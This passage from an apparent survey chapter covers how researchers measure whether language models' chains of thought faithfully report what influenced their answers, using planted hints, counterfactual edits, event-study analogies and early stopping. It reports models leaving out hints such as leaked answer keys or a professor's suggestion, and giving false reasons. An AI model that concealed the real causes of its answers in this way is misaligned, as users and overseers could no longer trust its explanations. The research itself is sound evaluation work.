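Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 reasoning traces. The traces came from twelve open-weight models that answered 498 questions with five kinds of planted hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. Young kept only the traces in which the model had switched to the hinted answer. The first classifier searched for 38 phrase patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second, which Young calls the pipeline, ran the same search and sent the traces without a match to three language models for a majority vote. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

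The phrase search found acknowledgement in 74.4% of the traces, the pipeline in 82.6% and Sonnet in 69.7%, so the highest and lowest rates were 12.9 percentage points apart. For some kinds of hint the gap was much larger:

| Kind of hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Agreement beyond chance (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: someone, such as a professor, suggests the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency: the model supposedly gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
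| Metadata: data attached to the question contain the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethical: the answer comes from unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader: code for marking the question reveals the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

(The phrase search is missing from the table because Young's figures for it by kind of hint average about 82%, which doesn't fit the overall 74.4%.)

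The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two classifiers would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On sycophancy hints, the pipeline and Sonnet agreed on 56.5% of the traces. Given how often each found acknowledgement, they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance, so κ is only 0.06. In nearly all the disagreements, only the pipeline found acknowledgement (883 traces, compared with 2 where only Sonnet did).

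In a typical case from Young, a model writes that the professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as acknowledgement, but Sonnet doesn't, because the text presents the analysis as the reason and the professor's view as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible, but Sonnet's seems better for judging faithfulness. Every trace in the set comes from a model that had switched to the hinted answer, so "I also arrive at B" is probably a false claim of independence, though some models might have switched without the hint.

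Sonnet wasn't always the stricter judge, however. It counted a vague reference to the "expected format", which the phrase search had missed, as acknowledgement of a metadata hint. The pipeline's panel also received only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, so part of the gap may come from what the judges read rather than how they defined acknowledgement. Young had no human labels to show which classifier was more accurate.

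The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Switching from the pipeline to Sonnet moved Qwen3.5-27B from first to seventh of the twelve models and OLMo-3.1-32B from ninth to third. A published ranking based on one classifier may therefore depend as much on the classifier as on the models.

### The dispute over omitted causes

Hint tests count it as a failure when a model doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer, whichever rule they use. Barez and colleagues support this, because they require a faithful chain of thought to disclose every critical cause. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that this approach confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation follows many paths in parallel, and any written account has to compress it, so even an accurate account will leave out some influences.

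To support this, the paper applies two other tests to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. One replaces the whole chain with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The other trains the model to unlearn a single reasoning step, then checks whether the answer it gives without a chain changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, more than half the chains passed the unlearning test with every dataset and every kind of hint. Other results varied widely. On the three-dots test, 47 of 65 chains passed in one setting and none of 188 in another. Some high pass rates are also based on few chains. For Llama-3-8B, 25 of 28 chains passed the unlearning test in one setting, but 318 had failed the hint test, and the unlearning test couldn't be used on the other 290.

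These tests show whether the written steps affected the answer, but not whether the text includes everything that affected it. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, a model that had received a hint reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay unobstructed. The answer may well have depended on that step, but a reader can't tell from the text why the model chose such a strained reading.

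The same limit applies to their mediation analysis, which splits a hint's effect into two parts. Here p is the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original chain) − p(original question, original chain)

indirect effect = p(original question, chain written after the hint) − p(original question, original chain)

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models. The hint therefore influenced their answers partly through the written reasoning, even though that reasoning never mentioned it.

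Zaman and Srivastava also introduce a measure called faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts acknowledges the hint. If n sampled chains end in the hinted answer and c of them acknowledge it, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. They drew 128 chains per question and averaged the results. With the professor's hint, Google's gemma-3-4b reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in metadata or consisted of black squares marking an answer, extra attempts barely helped the small models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steady rise with the professor's hint points to incompleteness, and that faithfulness occurring at random would not produce it.

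That argument is mistaken, because random acknowledgement also produces a steady rise. If 10 chains in 100 acknowledge the hint by chance, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.84. An acknowledgement rate close to zero is enough to make the curve nearly flat. The measure also samples more chains rather than longer ones, so it is weak evidence that the original chains were too short to acknowledge the hint.

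Zaman and Srivastava's judge model adds further doubt. It matched their own labels on 80 of 100 chains, but the error rates they report imply that only 16 of those chains acknowledged the hint, so a judge that always answered "no" would have matched 84. Their judge found 5 of the 16 and wrongly counted 9 other chains as acknowledging the hint. Each extra attempt adds another chance of that second kind of error. The three-dots and unlearning results are safer, since they barely changed when Zaman and Srivastava kept only chains without hint words.

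They show that an explanation can leave out a hint and still contain relevant steps, but not that the omission is harmless. Barez and colleagues, whose definition already allows for some compression, add that a high rate of acknowledging hints would not show that the other steps are faithful. The remaining disagreement is about whether a summary may omit a hint that changed the answer, which depends largely on what the user wants explained. If the user wants to know why the model answered B instead of the C it would have given without the hint, an explanation that omits the hint fails. If the user wants to know how B might follow from the facts, the same text could still be useful. Reporting that an explanation omitted an influential factor, and testing its written steps separately, is more accurate than calling the whole chain unfaithful.

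### A coding procedure

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, show that coders can agree well if the rules are clear. They inserted a reason for omitting an obvious item, such as Einstein from a list of great scientists, into a model's reasoning and later asked the model why the item was missing. Coders marked a reply as disclosure if it gave the inserted reason, as fabricated if it gave a specific but different reason, and as evasive if it was vaguer. Three people who had not helped develop the method coded 500 replies with a κ of 0.87. Most disagreements were about weak allusions, such as "I had some concerns about including" the item.

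Those categories don't separate a passing mention from a denial. For a factor that has been shown to matter, say the postcode in the loan example, a fuller set would be:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Cited as a reason | "Defaults are common in this postcode, which counts against approval." |
| Mentioned only | "The applicant lives in this postcode and rents a flat." |
| Denied | "The postcode played no part in this decision." |
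| Absent | The text never refers to the postcode or the area. |
| Unclear | "Some of the applicant's circumstances raise concerns." |

The scoring can then proceed as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, write down the categories, the rules for borderline cases and which text to score. If a language model does the coding, publish its full prompt.
2. Use at least two coders or classifiers that work independently and don't know whether the edit changed the decision. Have people code a sample even if models do the rest, because two models can share the same mistakes.
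3. Let coders choose "unclear", and report how often they did.
4. Report κ for each kind of factor as well as overall. Young's overall figure of 0.28 hid the fact that agreement on sycophancy hints was barely better than chance. For comparison, two human coders in Arcuschin and colleagues' study reached 0.74. Where people have coded a sample, also report how many true citations the classifier missed and how many it invented, since overall accuracy can hide both.
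5. Give a range. The low end counts only the texts that every coder marked as citing the factor, and the high end adds those that any coder marked as citing it or as unclear.

Suppose the postcode changed the decision in 200 cases. Both coders find it cited as a reason in 90 of the explanations, and at least one coder chooses "cited" or "unclear" in another 24. The disclosure rate is then between 45% and 57%. If a second model's range is 50% to 60%, the study hasn't shown which model discloses the postcode more often.

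## Changing the alleged cause and watching the outcome

To calculate the disclosure rate in the postcode example, the tester had to know which decisions the postcode had changed. Finding this out takes an experiment in which the tester changes the alleged cause, keeps everything else the same, and compares the outcome with what would have happened without the change. Economists can only estimate what would have happened, and their method shows model testers how to allow for chance.

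### How an event study works

MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the usual procedure for a company's shares:

1. Choose the event and the event window, which is the period over which to measure its effect. The window usually includes the following day, because companies often make announcements after the market closes.
2. Estimate the normal return, meaning the return to expect without the event. The data come from an earlier period, such as the previous 120 trading days. If the event itself were in that period, its effect would distort the estimate of what is normal.
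3. Subtract the normal return from the actual one to get the abnormal return.
4. Test whether the abnormal return is larger than ordinary variation would produce.

Researchers should choose both the events and the event window before they look at prices. Otherwise they can widen the window until it includes a price move that fits their explanation.

The most common way to estimate the normal return is the market model that Boudoukh and colleagues used, which assumes a stable relationship between the share and the market:

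normal return = α + β × market return

Suppose a company announces a product recall. Its α is 0 and its β is 1.2, so its shares normally move 1.2 times as much as the market. On the day of the announcement the market rises 0.5% and the shares fall 4.0%:

normal return = 0 + 1.2 × 0.5% = 0.6%

abnormal return = −4.0% − 0.6% = −4.6%

On ordinary days the share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, so

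t = −4.6% ÷ 1.5% ≈ −3.1

If abnormal returns followed a normal distribution, one this large would occur by chance about once every two years. Large moves in share prices are more common than that distribution predicts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that rate suggests.

If the recall really reduced the value of the shares by only 2%, a test on that one day would detect the effect about a quarter of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. Averaging over 25 similar recalls would cut the standard error from 1.5% to 0.3%, making a 2% effect easy to detect. MacKinlay warns that a test on a single event is unlikely to be useful, but American courts often have to rely on one. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* points out that academics designed the method for many firms or many events, while a fraud case typically depends on how individual events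 affected one company's shares.

MacKinlay's example uses 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, from 1989 to 1993. An announcement counted as good news if earnings beat analysts' average forecast by more than 2.5%, and as bad news if they fell short by more than that.

| | Good news | No news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of announcements | 189 | 173 | 238 |
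| Average abnormal return on the day | +0.97% | −0.09% | −0.68% |
| Standard error | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Total abnormal return over the previous 20 days | +1.00% | +0.24% | −0.86% |

Prices rose on good news, fell on bad news, and hardly moved when an announcement matched the forecast. But about half of the total reaction came before the announcement, as investors gradually learned what to expect, so a researcher who measured only the announcement day would miss that half.

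The abnormal return also includes the effect of anything else that happened in the window. If the company's chief executive resigned on the afternoon of the recall, the −4.6% reflects both events, and that figure alone can't show how much each contributed. Economists call the resignation a confounding event. They can exclude recalls that coincide with one, or shorten the window to a few minutes if the two announcements came at different times. Averaging over many recalls also helps, unless resignations tend to accompany recalls.

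### One announcement, many pieces of news

A short window doesn't remove the problem completely, because a single announcement can contain several pieces of news. The US employment report gives the number of new jobs, the unemployment rate and average hourly earnings, along with about 40 pages of other data. Economists can measure the surprise in the headline figures by comparing them with forecasts collected in surveys, but nobody collects forecasts for the rest of the data.

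Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Wright (2019, published 2020), in *Missing Events in Event Studies*, examined how much the unmeasured news matters. They took US interest rates in the 20 minutes around economic announcements between 1992 and 2018. Little else should move interest rates in so short a time, yet surprises in the headline figures explained less than 40% of the variance. They then added a term for the rest of the news:

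change in interest rate = β × headline surprise + γ × d × f + remainder

The variable d is 1 if the window contained an announcement and 0 otherwise, and f stands for whatever else investors learned from the announcement. f was estimated by comparing announcement windows with the same 20 minutes on days without an announcement. Including f raised the explained share to over 90%.

The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because they inferred f from the same movements it explains. But they showed that the unexplained movements were concentrated around announcements and followed a common pattern across short-term and long-term rates. They also tested the main rival explanation, that surveys measure expectations badly. For four of the announcements, traders could bet on the figure until shortly before its release. Measuring surprises against those bets instead of the surveys made the estimated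 effects only 5% to 15% larger, far too little to explain the gap.

As with temperature and orange juice, a poor measure of the cause had made its effect look small. A single edit to a prompt can also change several things. A tester who raises the income in a loan application also lowers the ratio of debt to income, and may make the stated job less believable. All of these changes affect the answer, so only part of the result is due to income itself.

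### The same test on a model

The steps of an event study carry over to a model almost one for one:

| Event study | Test on a model |
|---|---|
| Choose the event and the window before looking at prices | Choose the factor, the edit and the number of runs before looking at answers |
| Estimate the normal return from earlier days | Run the original prompt many times and count how often the answer changes |
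| Subtract the normal return | Subtract that rate from the rate after the edit |
| Divide by the standard error | Divide by the standard error |

Suppose the bank's model usually rejects an application and gives low income as the reason. The tester runs the original application 200 times, and the model departs from its usual answer in 8 of them, or 4%. The tester then raises the income to that of a typical approved applicant and runs the application another 200 times. Now the model departs from its usual answer in 44 runs, or 22%. The difference is 18 percentage points:

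standard error = √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 200 + 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.032

z = 0.18 ÷ 0.032 ≈ 5.6

Chance almost never produces a difference that large, so income did affect the decision. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 12 to 24 points. But the model still rejected the application in 78% of the runs with a higher income. If its stated reason for rejecting the loan was low income, this result supports that reason only weakly.

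Running each version once would be much less informative. If the model gives a stray answer 4% of the time, two runs of the same application disagree about 7.7% of the time (2 × 0.04 × 0.96). A tester who made an irrelevant edit to 1,000 such applications and ran each version once would see about 77 decisions change.

The 200 runs also cover only one application. To claim that income affects the model's lending decisions in general, the tester needs many applications. More runs of the same application won't help, just as more detailed price data for a single recall wouldn't show how recalls usually affect prices.

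### Planted hints

A planted hint adds a factor to the prompt instead of editing one already there. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues built cues into prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from an authority. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. In another of their experiments, which Matton and colleagues describe, the models had to choose between two people in a deliberately ambiguous situation. The questions included weak evidence about each person, which the models could use to justify choices that came from social stereotypes.

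In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the models were probably not leaving it out just to be brief.

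*Lie to Me*, from March 2026, extended this test to the twelve open-weight models whose traces Young used to compare classifiers. Each model answered 300 general exam questions and 198 graduate-level science questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Five of the hints were also in Young's comparison. The sixth only moved a wrong answer to the top of the list.

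The models differed greatly in how easily hints swayed them. Averaged over the six kinds, the share of answers that switched to the hinted one ran from 20% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 45% for Qwen3.5-27B. They also differed in how often they acknowledged the hint afterwards. Here are the results for eight of them, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge in the first column and a simple keyword search in the other two:

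| Model | Acknowledged as a reason (judge) | Keyword in the thinking text | Keyword in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
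| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The other four models scored between 56% and 63% with the judge. Across all twelve models, the keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Lie to Me* calls this suppression, which may be too strong a word, because the prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer, and a reply that only says "B" leaves out every reason, not just the hint. Even so, a user who sees only the answer would almost never learn about the hint from GPT-OSS-120B, but usually would from Qwen3.5-27B.

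DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% here and 39% in the 2025 experiment. The new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judges applied different standards, which the previous section showed can matter a lot. An acknowledgement rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, and it is weak evidence about the model in general.

*Lie to Me* also lacks a proper baseline. It ran each question only once without a hint, at a setting meant to make the output repeatable, so some of the switches may be due to chance. The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top, gives a rough estimate of how many, since it led to a switch in only 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3%. If all of those switches were due to chance, a similar number would make little difference to the result for the leaked answer key, which led to 3,232 switches. But it could account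 for more than a quarter of the 650 switches after the hint that the model had previously given a certain answer. A model can't truthfully acknowledge the influence of a hint that had no effect, so excluding those cases could raise the acknowledgement rate for that hint from 36% to about 50%.

### Scoring influence and mention together

Hint experiments count only influential hints, so they reward a model for mentioning everything. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, prevent this by also counting the edits that had no effect. Their measure, Phi-CCT (CCT stands for correlational counterfactual test), is the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose a tester makes 200 edits:

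| | Explanation mentions the edit | Explanation doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit changed the answer | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Edit didn't change the answer | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

phi = (30 × 100 − 20 × 50) ÷ √(50 × 150 × 80 × 120) ≈ 0.24

Phi is 1 if the model mentions exactly the edits that mattered, and 0 if its mentions are unrelated to whether an edit mattered. This model would score 60% in a hint experiment because it mentions 30 of the 50 edits that mattered. But it also mentions a third of the edits that made no difference, so its mentions give only a little information about which edits mattered. A model that mentioned all 200 edits would score 100% in the hint experiment, but its phi would be no better than zero.

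Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models by inserting a random adjective or adverb into each question. In one example, a man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and Qwen2.5-72B had to decide whether this means that the man is outdoors. The model was at first almost certain that the text didn't give enough information to tell. Changing "the building" to "the greyish building" made it 94% certain that the man was outdoors. Its new explanation cited the sweeping but didn't mention the colour. An advantage of choosing edits at random is that they can test words, like this one, that few people would think of testing.

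But phi depends on how often edits change the answer, and random edits rarely do. On one of the three sets of questions, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer. Suppose the model in the table still mentioned 60% of influential edits and 33% of the others, but only 1.4% of edits were influential. Its phi would fall from 0.24 to about 0.07. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a second measure. They ask for explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plot the two mention rates against each other. The area under the curve is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about which edits were influential, and 1 if they identify those edits perfectly. For the model in the table it would be about 0.63, however rare the influential edits were.

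Larger models scored higher than smaller ones on both measures. Siegel and colleagues caution that their questions were about common sense, where the real reason for an answer is usually socially acceptable. These scores may not apply to a biased loan decision.

### Comparing the size of each effect

Phi treats influence as all or nothing, but the score from Matton and colleagues, described in the previous section, also accounts for the size of each factor's effect. To calculate the score, they had GPT-4o remove or swap each factor in a question, then ran each version 50 times.

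One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it was impossible to tell:

| Factor | Actual effect on GPT-4o's answers | Share of explanations presenting it as a cause |
|---|---|---|
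| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's explanations cited the ambiguity of the men's actions. But when Matton and colleagues removed the mention of the men's wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous as before. Mentioning wealth seems to have made the model cautious, probably because of its safety training. The explanations left this out and gave the wrong reason, though the caution itself may be a good thing.

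The faithfulness score for this question was −0.34. The plain correlation between the two columns is −0.50, but a correlation over three factors is very unreliable, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information from all the questions. On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but even with pooling, the intervals were wide and overlapped heavily. On 30 medical questions, the same models scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively.

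This doesn't show that the older GPT-3.5 explains itself better. The findings about model size also seem to conflict. Siegel and colleagues found that larger models did better within each family, while *Lie to Me* found almost no relationship between size and acknowledgement across nine families. Both could be right, because differences in training between families could hide an effect of size within each one.

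The individual factors are more useful than the overall score. In one medical question, a patient had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), yet no explanation cited it. The explanations almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.07 and 0.10. A doctor who knew this could, for example, check how the model handles a patient's mental state in other cases.

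### Training models to mention what influenced them

Researchers who can measure whether a model mentions the factors that influenced its answer can also train it to mention them. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* tested this on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers edited questions by inserting a random word or adding someone's opinion, such as a teacher's belief that a certain wrong answer was right. They rewarded the model for mentioning an edit that had influenced its answer and for leaving out one that had not. Half of the edits were influential, so the model could not do well by always mentioning the edit or by never mentioning it.

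These are the Phi-CCT scores before and after training, when the edits in the test were of the same kind as in training:

| Model and kind of edit | New questions from the same datasets | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

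Both models improved greatly on familiar kinds of question. On other datasets, the improvement nearly disappeared for random words, but much of it remained for opinions.

The models may have learned something simpler than recognising influence. They write the explanation after the answer, and the inserted opinion names an answer. A model could do well just by mentioning the teacher whenever its own answer matched the teacher's. That rule would work on any dataset, and it would be useless for random words, which is roughly the pattern in the table. One result doesn't fit. Llama trained only on opinions also improved on random words, from 0.05 to 0.18, although Qwen didn't. (The paper's text describes this transfer in the opposite direction, but its table of results shows almost none that way.)

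The researchers also trained the models to say directly whether an edit had changed their answer. The correlation for Qwen's predictions about random words rose from 0.24 to 0.55. But when asked for ordinary explanations, the trained models still failed to mention the words that had influenced them.

### Edits that the model proposes itself

A tester can also ask the model which edit would have changed its answer. If the bank's model says it would have approved the loan with an income of $3,100 a month, the tester can enter $3,100 and see whether it approves the loan. The tester should also try $2,900, because if the model approves that too, $3,100 wasn't the threshold.

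*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on ten models with between one billion and more than 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, such as a film review, rewrote it as little as possible to reverse its own verdict, and then classified the new version. The success rate for reversing the verdict rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

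Kalyvas and colleagues take a model's success at reversing its own verdict as a sign that it can explain its decisions. But changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" in a review will reverse the verdict of any competent classifier, including the model itself. The success rate may therefore reflect how well the model reads and writes rather than any special knowledge of itself. A fairer test would compare how well the model's edits work on itself and on other models.

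In one version of the prompt, the model had to identify the key evidence for its verdict before editing that evidence. Its edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important, but they reversed its verdict less often. Asking for the evidence first therefore made the explanations more plausible but less faithful.

### When an edit gives the wrong answer

An edit can change the answer for a reason other than the one being tested. Random insertions produce phrases such as "a tutorially organized fashion", and a model may respond to the odd wording rather than the meaning. Siegel and colleagues had a language model rate how natural the edited sentences sounded. Many of the top 20% were still very unnatural, so they kept only the top 5%. Ordinary edits can cause the same problem. If an edit gives a part-time cleaner a monthly income of $30,000, the bank's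 model might reject the application as possible fraud.

Deleting a factor avoids strange values, but a missing income may itself look suspicious to a lender. The safest course is to make several edits to the same factor, such as raising the income to different believable levels and rewording the sentence that states it. If only one of these edits changes the answer, the cause is probably something peculiar to that edit.

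The opposite error occurs when two causes back each other up. Suppose another applicant has both a low income and two missed payments, and either would be enough for the model to reject the loan. Running each version 200 times might give these results:

| Edit | Rejections |
|---|---|
| None | 192 |
| Higher income | 188 |
| Missed payments cleared | 186 |
| Both | 30 |

When the tester changes one factor at a time, neither has an effect distinguishable from chance. A tester who stopped there would call the model's explanation false, even though it named the two factors that mattered. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when factors are correlated, and they suggest changing several factors together. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and even ten factors make 45 pairs. A sensible start is to jointly change all the factors that the explanation names.

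The tester can also start with an application that the model normally approves and change only the income to a low one. If the model now rejects the application, low income can be enough by itself to cause a rejection. But this doesn't show whether low income caused the original rejection, or whether the missed payments caused it and low income would have done so only in their absence. The model would give the same answers to every edit of the application in either case, so telling the two apart requires evidence from inside the model.

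## Checking whether the answer came before the reasons

The order of events can rule out a cause. If a share price jumps at 2:00 and the news comes out at 2:05, the news didn't cause the jump, unless someone leaked it or traders saw it coming. Traders often anticipate news. In MacKinlay's sample, about half of the reaction to earnings came before announcement day. A similar argument, also with exceptions, applies to a chain of thought. If a model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasons, the reasons probably didn't produce the answer, even though they come first on the page.

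### Before and after a price jump

To tell whether a jump came just before or just after a news item, researchers need prices by the minute. Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, used one-minute prices for 300 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange from 2015 to 2020 and matched them with Bloomberg headlines that named the company. They scored each minute's return against what was normal for that stock and time of day:

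jump score = return ÷ (recent volatility × usual pattern for that time of day)

They counted a score above about 4.4, in either direction, as a jump. Because jumps come in bursts, they grouped the jumps into clusters and dated each cluster by its first jump. They classed a cluster as news-related if it began between one minute before a headline and four minutes after it. The minute before allows for traders with a faster source and for clocks that disagree. They also dropped clusters that many stocks shared, since news about the whole economy could have caused those. Of the remaining 106,680 clusters, 1,073 (1%) were news-related, an even smaller share than Joulin and colleagues found.

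On average, volatility began to rise up to 75 minutes before jumps without news, but hardly rose before jumps with news. It also fell faster after jumps with news, as Joulin and colleagues had found. Marcaccioli and colleagues call the news-driven jumps exogenous, because their cause lies outside the market. They call the others endogenous and think they come from feedback, in which traders react to small price moves and their trades cause larger ones.

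They then tried to classify individual jumps from this shape alone. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen jump with news scores higher than a randomly chosen jump without. As in Siegel and colleagues' test, 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.72 on jumps not used to fit the classifier. This supports a real difference between the groups, but it is too low to establish the cause of any one jump. Only 321 of the 5,782 jumps in this part of the study had news, so most of the jumps the classifier labeled news-driven would probably have had no news.

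Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024), in *Riding Wavelets*, let the shapes sort themselves without using news labels. Wavelets are short wave-like patterns, and comparing them with the price record shows how activity changes around a jump over both short and long intervals. In 37,452 jumps by American stocks from 2015 to 2022, the main difference was a kind of asymmetry, which a simpler formula from the earlier study expresses well:

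asymmetry = (activity after − activity before) ÷ (activity after + activity before)

Endogenous jumps score near zero and exogenous ones score well above it. Aubrun and colleagues also unexpectedly found jumps with a negative score, where activity builds up and then quickly stops. These may occur when traders are waiting for a scheduled announcement that turns out to be dull.

About half of the jumps had the shape of an exogenous jump, but only about 4.3% fell within three minutes of a news item. News missing from the records explains part of this gap. On 24 September 2019, 248 stocks jumped in the same minute when Nancy Pelosi announced a formal impeachment inquiry into President Trump, and a feed of company news would not include that. Contagion may explain more of the gap. If one stock jumps for no outside reason, traders in related stocks may treat the jump as news, and those stocks then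 jump without any build-up. The opposite mistake also happens when traders act early on leaked or scheduled news, which makes an exogenous jump look endogenous. A quiet hour before a jump therefore shows that the market was surprised, but it does not show that news caused the surprise.

### Interrupting the reasoning

With a chain of thought, a tester doesn't have to rely on the record of what happened. The tester can interrupt the reasoning or tamper with it:

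| Test | What the tester does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Cuts the chain after some step and asks for the answer | Whether the later steps changed the answer |
| Removal | Deletes the whole chain or replaces it with dots | Whether the model needed the text at all |
| Corruption | Puts an error into one step | Whether the answer follows the text |
| Replacement | Swaps in a paraphrase, or a chain that supports another answer | Whether the wording matters, or whether a contrary argument wins |

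In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried all of these except the contrary chain on a model with 175 billion parameters. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its chains averaged only four sentences. The first two columns of figures below give, roughly, how often an interruption or a planted mistake changed the answer, averaged over different points in the chain:

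| Questions | Early stopping | Planted mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the algebra questions, the model's answer with the full chain of reasoning differed from its answer with no chain more than 60% of the time. On three easier sets, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time.

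One algebra question said that 30% of a people called Huhulians own a television, and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues changed the second figure in the model's reasoning to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The written step clearly affected the answer.

The model was no more accurate with the chain replaced by dots than with no reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from extra computing time. Paraphrased chains worked about as well as the originals, so the model wasn't relying on a hidden code in the wording.

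On the logic questions, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Reasoning can therefore cause a model's answers without making them much more accurate, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would miss its influence.

### Following the model's confidence

Early stopping is more informative if the tester records the model's confidence as well as its answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, did this after every step:

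confidence after step i = probability of the eventual answer, given the question and the first i steps

If the reasoning is only a justification, this probability should start high and stay there. If the reasoning does some work, it should move.

The researchers compared three kinds of model on questions about common sense, logic and science. Instruction-tuned models are trained to follow requests. Reasoning models are trained further, with reinforcement learning, to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Distilled models are smaller and are trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. The distilled models' final answer differed from their initial one in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning models.

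In the instruction-tuned models, confidence mostly stayed flat, except on hard science questions. In the distilled models, it often rose sharply at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model needed the whole chain. But confidence may have risen only because the last step stated the answer. A tester can check this by removing any sentence that states the answer and then measuring confidence.

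They also planted hints and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. In two small distilled models, chains that never mentioned the hint still raised the model's confidence in the hinted answer step by step, although one would expect an unacknowledged hint to settle the answer before the reasoning began. In the reasoning models, confidence in the hinted answer was high from the start, even when the chain acknowledged the hint. So whether a chain reports the real cause of an answer does not show whether the chain influenced that answer.

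*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives another reason to distinguish influence from faithfulness. Models gave the same answer with and without reasoning mostly on questions where they started with a strong belief, but unfaithful reasoning was more likely where that belief was weak. Counting unchanged answers is therefore a poor way to count unfaithful explanations.

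### Corrupting a step

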